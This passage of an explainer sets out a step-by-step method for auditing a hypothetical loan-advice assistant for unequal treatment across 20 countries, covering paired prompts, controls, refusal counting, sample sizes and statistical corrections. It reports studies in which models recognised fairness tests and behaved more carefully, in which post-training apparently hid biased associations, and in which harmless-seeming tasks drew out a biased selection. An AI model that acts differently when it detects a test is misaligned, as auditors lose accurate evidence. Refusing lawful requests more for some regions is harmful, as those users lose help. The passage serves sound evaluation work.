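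Further training changes the model itself, but it can also fail or only hide the associations. Col and Chan's attempt to train away location leakage had no significant effect. Post-trained models show less bias, which Elbouanani and colleagues interpret as post-training limiting what models express while leaving the associations intact. Yahia and colleagues' experiments on activations support this view for other stereotypes.

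A suppressed association might return when a user combines several harmless tasks. Janowicz and colleagues asked GPT-4o to invent realistic residents of Los Angeles, then asked a fresh session to choose which of them had a criminal record, for a crime novel. White people made up about 27% of the residents but less than 6% of those selected as having a record. The researchers do not present this as proof of racial bias, since they did not control for age or other factors. But the same model would normally refuse a direct question about which ethnic groups are criminal, so tests that use only direct questions could miss such patterns.

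Even a successful correction may not hold when a model reads new text. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media before asking about territorial disputes, and the answers shifted towards the claims of the country the articles came from. The effect was strongest for English-language media aimed at foreign readers. A model connected to web search could pick up a slant this way regardless of how its developer trained it.

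Changing activations while a model runs could in principle weaken an association without retraining, but the steering experiments on countries have not tested whether this makes a model choose more fairly between people.

There is much less evidence about decisions than about ratings and wording. In the mortgage test described earlier, running the same models inside a specialised agent narrowed the gap in suspicion between English and non-English names. The models had not changed, so their associations presumably remained, and the bias could reappear in another product that uses the same model. Still, customers benefit from being asked fewer unjustified questions about their deposits.

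## How to carry out an audit of regional treatment

Suppose a company offers an assistant that advises small businesses on loans, and an auditor wants to know whether it serves users in 20 countries equally well. Business owners ask it how much they could borrow, which documents a bank will want and how likely an application is to succeed. Bad or discouraging advice could stop a sound business from applying, even though the assistant doesn't decide who gets a loan. The company and its figures are invented, but most of the methods come from published audits and guidance.

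### What counts as equal treatment

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to measure its components separately. The guidance is mainly for tests of what a model can do and excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, such as bias audits, but this advice suits both.

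The loan audit checks whether the assistant refuses lawful requests from some countries more often than from others, and whether it gives some countries worse or gloomier advice when it does answer. The refusal rate should be the same in every country. Advice should reflect differences in banks, taxes and interest rates, but it should be equally accurate about local rules everywhere, and businesses with the same finances and lending conditions should get the same assessment.

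Before seeing the results, the auditor also decides how large a gap would matter. Otherwise, the auditor could call any gap serious or trivial. In this audit, the threshold is five percentage points in the refusal rate.

### Choosing the countries

The auditor picks five countries from each of four groups: rich with much text written about them, rich with little (such as Brunei), poor with much (such as India) and poor with little (such as Malawi). This lets the auditor separate the effect of wealth from the effect of scarce text. A random sample of 20 countries could not do this, because rich countries usually have more text written about them. The auditor can make a rough estimate of the amount of text by counting how often a country's name occurs in an open training dataset.

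The auditor includes both the capital and a small town for each country, because a model may have detailed information about the capital but base its answers about the town on the country's reputation. The auditor leaves out heavily sanctioned countries or reports their results separately, since there may be a legal reason for an assistant to refuse to help with loans there.

### Writing the pairs

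Comparing the answers that real users in each country received would not isolate the effect of country, because the users' businesses would differ too. Knowledge at Wharton's *how to detect bias in large language models* describes a hiring study in which a widely used measure, the adverse impact ratio, gave results too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers then changed only the names and pronouns in otherwise identical applications.

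A prompt in the loan audit might read: "I run a bakery with four employees in [place]. We have traded for three years and never missed a payment. How much could I borrow for a new oven?" Only the place changes. Any sums of money added to the prompt need care, because yearly sales of $40,000 would suggest a struggling bakery in Norway but possibly a thriving one in Malawi. The auditor therefore writes one version with the same dollar amounts everywhere and another with amounts scaled to local incomes, and reports the results of both.

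The place can enter a prompt in several ways, each of which changes something else as well.

| How the prompt signals the region | Example | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated origin | "I run a bakery in Kenya" | Makes the country prominent, so the model may be more careful |
| Address | A street in Kisumu | Suggests a rich or poor area, a city or a village |
| Owner's name | Wanjiru Kamau | Suggests ethnicity, gender and perhaps religion, while the owner may live in Leeds |
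| Language | The same request in Swahili | Affects how well the model understands and writes |

An audit's result can depend on which of these cues it uses. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and measured how each cue changed the answers. The same kind of cue had almost the same effect for Black and white users (a correlation of 0.98), while different cues for the same group had less similar effects (0.66). In its legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some cues and white users with others.

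The study covered race and gender in the United States, so the figures for countries may differ. Still, an audit using only names could easily reach a different conclusion from one using only stated origin. The loan audit uses stated origin for its main test because the assistant's users enter their location when they sign up. It then repeats a smaller set of prompts with the other cues.

### Controls

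The auditor also runs every prompt with no location, with the location given as "Unknown", and with an invented country. These versions are needed to check whether the assistant treats Kenyans worse than it would treat someone whose country it didn't know, because a difference between Kenya and Norway does not show this.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No location and "Unknown" | The effect of having a location field at all |
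| "Unknown" and the invented country | The effect of naming any country |
| The invented country and Kenya | The effect of this particular country |

The last comparison is imperfect, because the assistant may notice that the invented country doesn't exist. The auditor counts such answers separately.

Another control is to change a detail that should not matter, such as the owner's hobby. If this alters the advice as much as changing the country does, the country effect may only reflect the model's general sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

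An audit that finds no difference also needs evidence that its method could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models 40,726 requests, mostly about hiring, consumer credit and emergency medicine, in which names signalled the applicants' race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. To test their method, they added artificial gaps to some of the results. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. The loan auditor can run the same test by changing some of the answers for one country into refusals and checking that the analysis detects the resulting gap.

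### Running the assistant

The test should run the assistant under the same conditions as ordinary use, with the company's own system prompt, the same access to web search and the same way of passing on the user's location. Even where the location is placed can affect the answers. In Col and Chan's test of Llama, the word "Unknown" appeared in 0.5% of answers when it was in the user profile and in 2.2% when it was in the system prompt. An outside auditor who can't see the system prompt can send at least some of the prompts through the public product.

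The auditor leaves the temperature at the product's setting. If the assistant refuses a request from one country 10% of the time and the same request from another 15% of the time, testing at a temperature of zero would probably produce no refusals for either country and hide the gap. If the rates were 40% and 60%, testing at zero could turn a gap of 20 points into one of 100.

Because answers vary, the auditor sends each prompt more than once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this helps. With *n* prompts and *K* answers to each, the variance of the average result is

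(variance between prompts + average variance within prompts ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

In Miller's example, the variance within prompts is twice the variance between them. Collecting two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new prompts reduces both parts of the variance, so it is usually the better use of money.

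### Comparisons between countries

Most prompts mention one country, as most users would. A smaller test uses prompts that name two. For example, the owner of shops in Ghana and Poland asks which shop should apply for a loan first.

The auditor asks every such question in both orders. Most of the models that Rozado (2026) tested tended to prefer the first of two job candidates when being chosen was favourable. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four applications, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 of a place. In comparable units, this was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the difference could be due to chance.

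The assistant may also answer that both shops have an equal chance, and it rates each application from 1 to 7. A forced choice would score a trivial preference the same as a strong one. If ties are allowed, though, a model may tie everything, as all five of Vohra and Ravikiran's models did with sets of identical applications. Those ties don't show how the models treat applications that differ, so the researchers also tested rankings of applications of four different qualities. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality and in each position. The loan audit rotates countries in the same way.

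### Recording refusals and answers

The auditor labels every response as a refusal, a partial refusal or a completed answer. "I can't advise on borrowing in your country, but here are some general tips" is a partial refusal. Partial refusals need their own category because hedging and refusing can affect different groups. In Kashif and colleagues' first set of prompts, 28 of 160 answers about Americans began with a reminder that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. But one of the models refused to discuss North Koreans far more often than Americans.

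The auditor has to report refusals and the quality of answers separately, then combine them. Suppose the assistant refuses 5% of requests from country A and 30% from country B, and that 88% of its answers for A and 90% of its answers for B are good. Judged by its answers alone, the assistant serves B slightly better, but a user in A gets a good answer 84% of the time (0.95 × 0.88) and a user in B only 63% of the time (0.70 × 0.90). The answers for B may also look better because the assistant refused the harder questions. To check this, the auditor compares quality only on prompts that the assistant answered for both countries.

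A small error in detecting refusals can hide most of a gap in refusal rates. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't" and at first missed the refusals that Llama wrote with a curly apostrophe. This alone would have cut the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15, and the gap from 42 percentage points to 8.

The search also made the opposite mistake in the first set, flagging four full answers because they contained a refusal phrase. All four were about North Koreans. Counting them as refusals would have raised the ratio from 2.15 to 2.25, because errors that fall mainly on one country do not cancel out.

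The loan auditor therefore converts all apostrophes to one form before searching. People then check a random sample of responses from every country and in every language, including responses the search did not flag. This check is still needed when a language model is used to find refusals, because the model can also make systematic mistakes, as ISED, a Canadian government department, notes in *What information should AI evaluators share?*

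People who know each country's banks check the accuracy of the advice. A language model can help score how encouraging each answer is, but it may itself associate countries with risk, so the auditor first replaces all place names with a neutral word. People also score a sample of the answers to check whether the model's scores can be trusted.

### How many prompts

The number of prompts depends on the smallest gap the audit must detect. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives a standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level:

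*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates and *n* is the number of prompts for each country. For rates of 10% and 15%, this gives

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 = 682

To detect a gap between 10% and 20%, about 200 prompts per country would be enough.

The formula assumes that each country gets different prompts, but the loan audit uses the same prompts for every country. If the assistant refuses a request for one country, it is more likely to refuse it for another. Subtracting one country's result from the other's on each prompt removes much of this shared variation. Testing 20 countries, however, calls for a stricter significance level. The table shows both effects, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between two countries' results and the strictest common correction, which divides the 5% level by 20.

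| Design | One comparison | 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each country | 680 | 1,300 |
| The same prompts for each country | 350 | 660 |

The auditor settles on 700 prompts. With 20 countries, three control versions and two answers to each prompt, the main test needs 32,200 requests.

The 700 prompts must be independent. Ten rewordings of the same bakery question are not ten independent prompts, because the assistant will probably treat them alike. If the auditor wrote 70 questions in ten wordings each, and results within a question had a correlation of 0.5, the 700 prompts would provide only as much information as about 127 independent ones (700 ÷ 5.5). Miller found that accounting for such groups could triple the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty.

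### Analysing the results

For each prompt *i*, the auditor calculates

difference = result for the country − average result for all 20 countries

The average of these differences is the country's gap. To find its margin of error, the auditor has a computer draw 700 prompts at random from the original 700, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Each time the computer draws a prompt, it includes all the answers to that prompt, because treating them as separate evidence would make the interval too narrow.

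This interval applies to loan questions of the same kind in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes estimating performance on a general class of questions from measuring it on one fixed set, which gives narrower intervals. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about future users needs the wider intervals. NIST also recommends mixed models, a form of regression that estimates how much results vary between prompts and between repeated answers to the same prompt. These models can be more precise but depend on more assumptions.

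If the assistant treated all 20 countries equally and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one gap looking significant at the 5% level would still be 64%. The auditor can therefore begin with a single test of whether the countries differ at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test, repeated-measures analysis of variance, for comparing several models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing several countries.

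The Benjamini–Hochberg method is a common way to find out which countries differ, and it aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the gaps reported. Each gap has a *p*-value, which measures how surprising the gap would be if there were no real difference. The method sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with 0.05 × *k* ÷ 20. Suppose the four smallest are as follows and the rest are above 0.05.

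| Country | *p*-value | Threshold | Reported as a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.001 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Q | 0.004 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| R | 0.012 | 0.0075 | No |
| S | 0.030 | 0.0100 | No |

Without the correction, the auditor would have reported all four. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every comparison, not just the ones an analyst chooses to publish. The loan auditor should likewise include comparisons of both advice and refusals in the correction.

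A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. If the interval for a country's gap runs from −2 to +7 points, the auditor has not ruled out the five-point gap that they called serious. To conclude that treatment is equal, the auditor needs an interval that lies entirely between −5 and +5. Vohra and Ravikiran used this kind of test, with limits set by the gaps in an earlier study. They could rule out gaps beyond those limits in rankings of job applicants, but not in rankings for credit or medical care.

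### Whether a gap survives the facts

Suppose the audit finds that the assistant estimates a lower chance of loan approval for bakeries in country B than for identical bakeries in country A. The difference may reflect prejudice, or it may reflect accurate information that banks in B lend less. To tell which, the auditor adds relevant facts in stages.

| Facts in the prompt | Country A | Country B | Gap |
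|---|---|---|---|
| Type of business only | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| Also three years of accounts and a clean repayment record | 75% | 61% | 14 points |
| Also the local approval rate for similar firms, the same in both | 76% | 73% | 3 points |

Good evidence about an applicant should shrink a justified gap, as in the earlier calculation with two countries' borrowers. Here the accounts removed a third of the gap. Most of the rest disappeared once the prompt stated the local approval rate, so that part came from an assumption about local banks. The auditor can check that assumption against real approval rates. If banks in B lend as readily as those in A, the assistant is discouraging people for no good reason. If the gap had stayed at 14 points after the last step, it would be much stronger evidence of prejudice.

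The auditor also compares how much favorable evidence raises the assistant's estimate in each region. If better accounts raise the estimate by 20 points in A but only 5 in B, the assistant is giving less weight to evidence from B. This would be reasonable only if accounts in B are less reliable.

### What can go wrong

A model may recognise the test and behave more carefully than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its own earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request had been for. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of requests to rank identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of requests to rank applications that also varied in quality, and none of the requests about a single applicant. When the question was multiple-choice and included a fairness test as an option, the models chose that option for 74% of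 requests in which the applicants did not differ in race or gender, which made the check useless. The loan auditor should therefore ask an open question, and rely mainly on prompts that mention one country.

An auditor with access to the model's activations can also test for bias by changing them directly. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) did this in four simulated tasks, including credit scoring, and often found substantial bias where comparing answers had shown little.

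Templates should include borderline cases, because clear-cut ones can hide differences in how the assistant treats countries. If every business in the prompts is excellent, the assistant will encourage all of them, whatever the country. A sign of this problem is that nearly all ratings are at one end of the scale. Elbouanani and colleagues wrote about 1,000 templates per task, with equal numbers for each correct answer, and required each template to make sense for any country. That requirement would exclude a loan question about hurricane insurance, for example, because it would not make sense in Mongolia.

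If an auditor uses only some of a set of matched templates, the groups being compared can end up with different prompts. When Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of their hiring test with new wording, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones, but the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Compared on the same applications, the effect of the new wording was about 0.01 points. An auditor can catch this error by checking that the prompts used for each country get the same average score in the version with no location.

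An auditor can easily mistake the effect of language for the effect of country. Suppose the loan auditor writes to the assistant in English as a British user and in Swahili as a Kenyan one, and finds refusal rates of 5% and 14%. To tell whether language or country explains the gap, the auditor also needs to write in Swahili as a British user and in English as a Kenyan one.

| User's country | English | Swahili |
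|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5% | 13% |
| Kenya | 6% | 14% |

Here the language accounts for eight of the nine points and the country for one. The company would need to improve the assistant's Swahili, and changing how it treats Kenyans would achieve little. Translation can also change the tone of a request, so native speakers should check the prompts.

*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) used Reddit posts originally written in four languages instead of translated prompts. The text is more natural as a result, but the posts don't match exactly across languages. Six models had more lopsided preferences between social groups on English posts from Australian forums than on those from Canadian forums. This difference could come from the topics discussed rather than the country.

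The same study shows how an average can hide differences. Sun measured how far ten repeated choices between two groups departed from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1. German and Spanish had almost the same average (0.319 and 0.315), but Spanish scored higher for gender and German for race and religion. The loan assistant could overrate shops in a country's capital and underrate farms, yet seem fair on average. The auditor should break each country's result down by type of business and size of town.

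Measuring the size of errors regardless of direction prevents them from cancelling, but a model that chose at random would still average 0.246 on Sun's scale, because ten random choices rarely split exactly five to five. Such a score is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the value expected by chance.

Finally, the company may update the assistant during the audit. If the auditor tests Kenya on Monday and Norway on Friday, the effect of an update on Wednesday could look like a difference between the countries. Sending requests for all 20 countries in random order prevents this. After the audit, the auditor can repeat 100 of the prompts every month and rerun the full test if the results change.

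### What a report must disclose

*Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most existing regulations and frameworks give little guidance on rigorous reporting, and proposes a structured format. ISED's disclosure list is a good starting point: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The loan auditor would have to state, for example, whether the assistant's maker paid for the audit.

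An audit of regions needs some further details.

| Item | What the loan report would state |
|---|---|
| Places | All 20 countries and their towns, how the auditor chose them, and which countries were left out |
| Cues | How the prompts signalled the region, with results for each cue |
| Conditions | Dates, system prompt, location field, temperature and web search |
| Refusals | Full and partial refusal rates for every country, before any filtering, and how people checked them |
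| Comparisons | The number planned and made, the correction used, and an interval for every gap |
| Sensitivity | The smallest gap the audit could detect |

Intervals matter most when readers want to rank countries or products. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, a score with an interval from 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers might be no better.

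The auditor should keep some of the test prompts private, as ISED recommends, because developers may train later models on the published ones, deliberately or not. If the loan assistant later improves only on the published prompts, it has probably learned how to answer those prompts rather than how to treat users equally.
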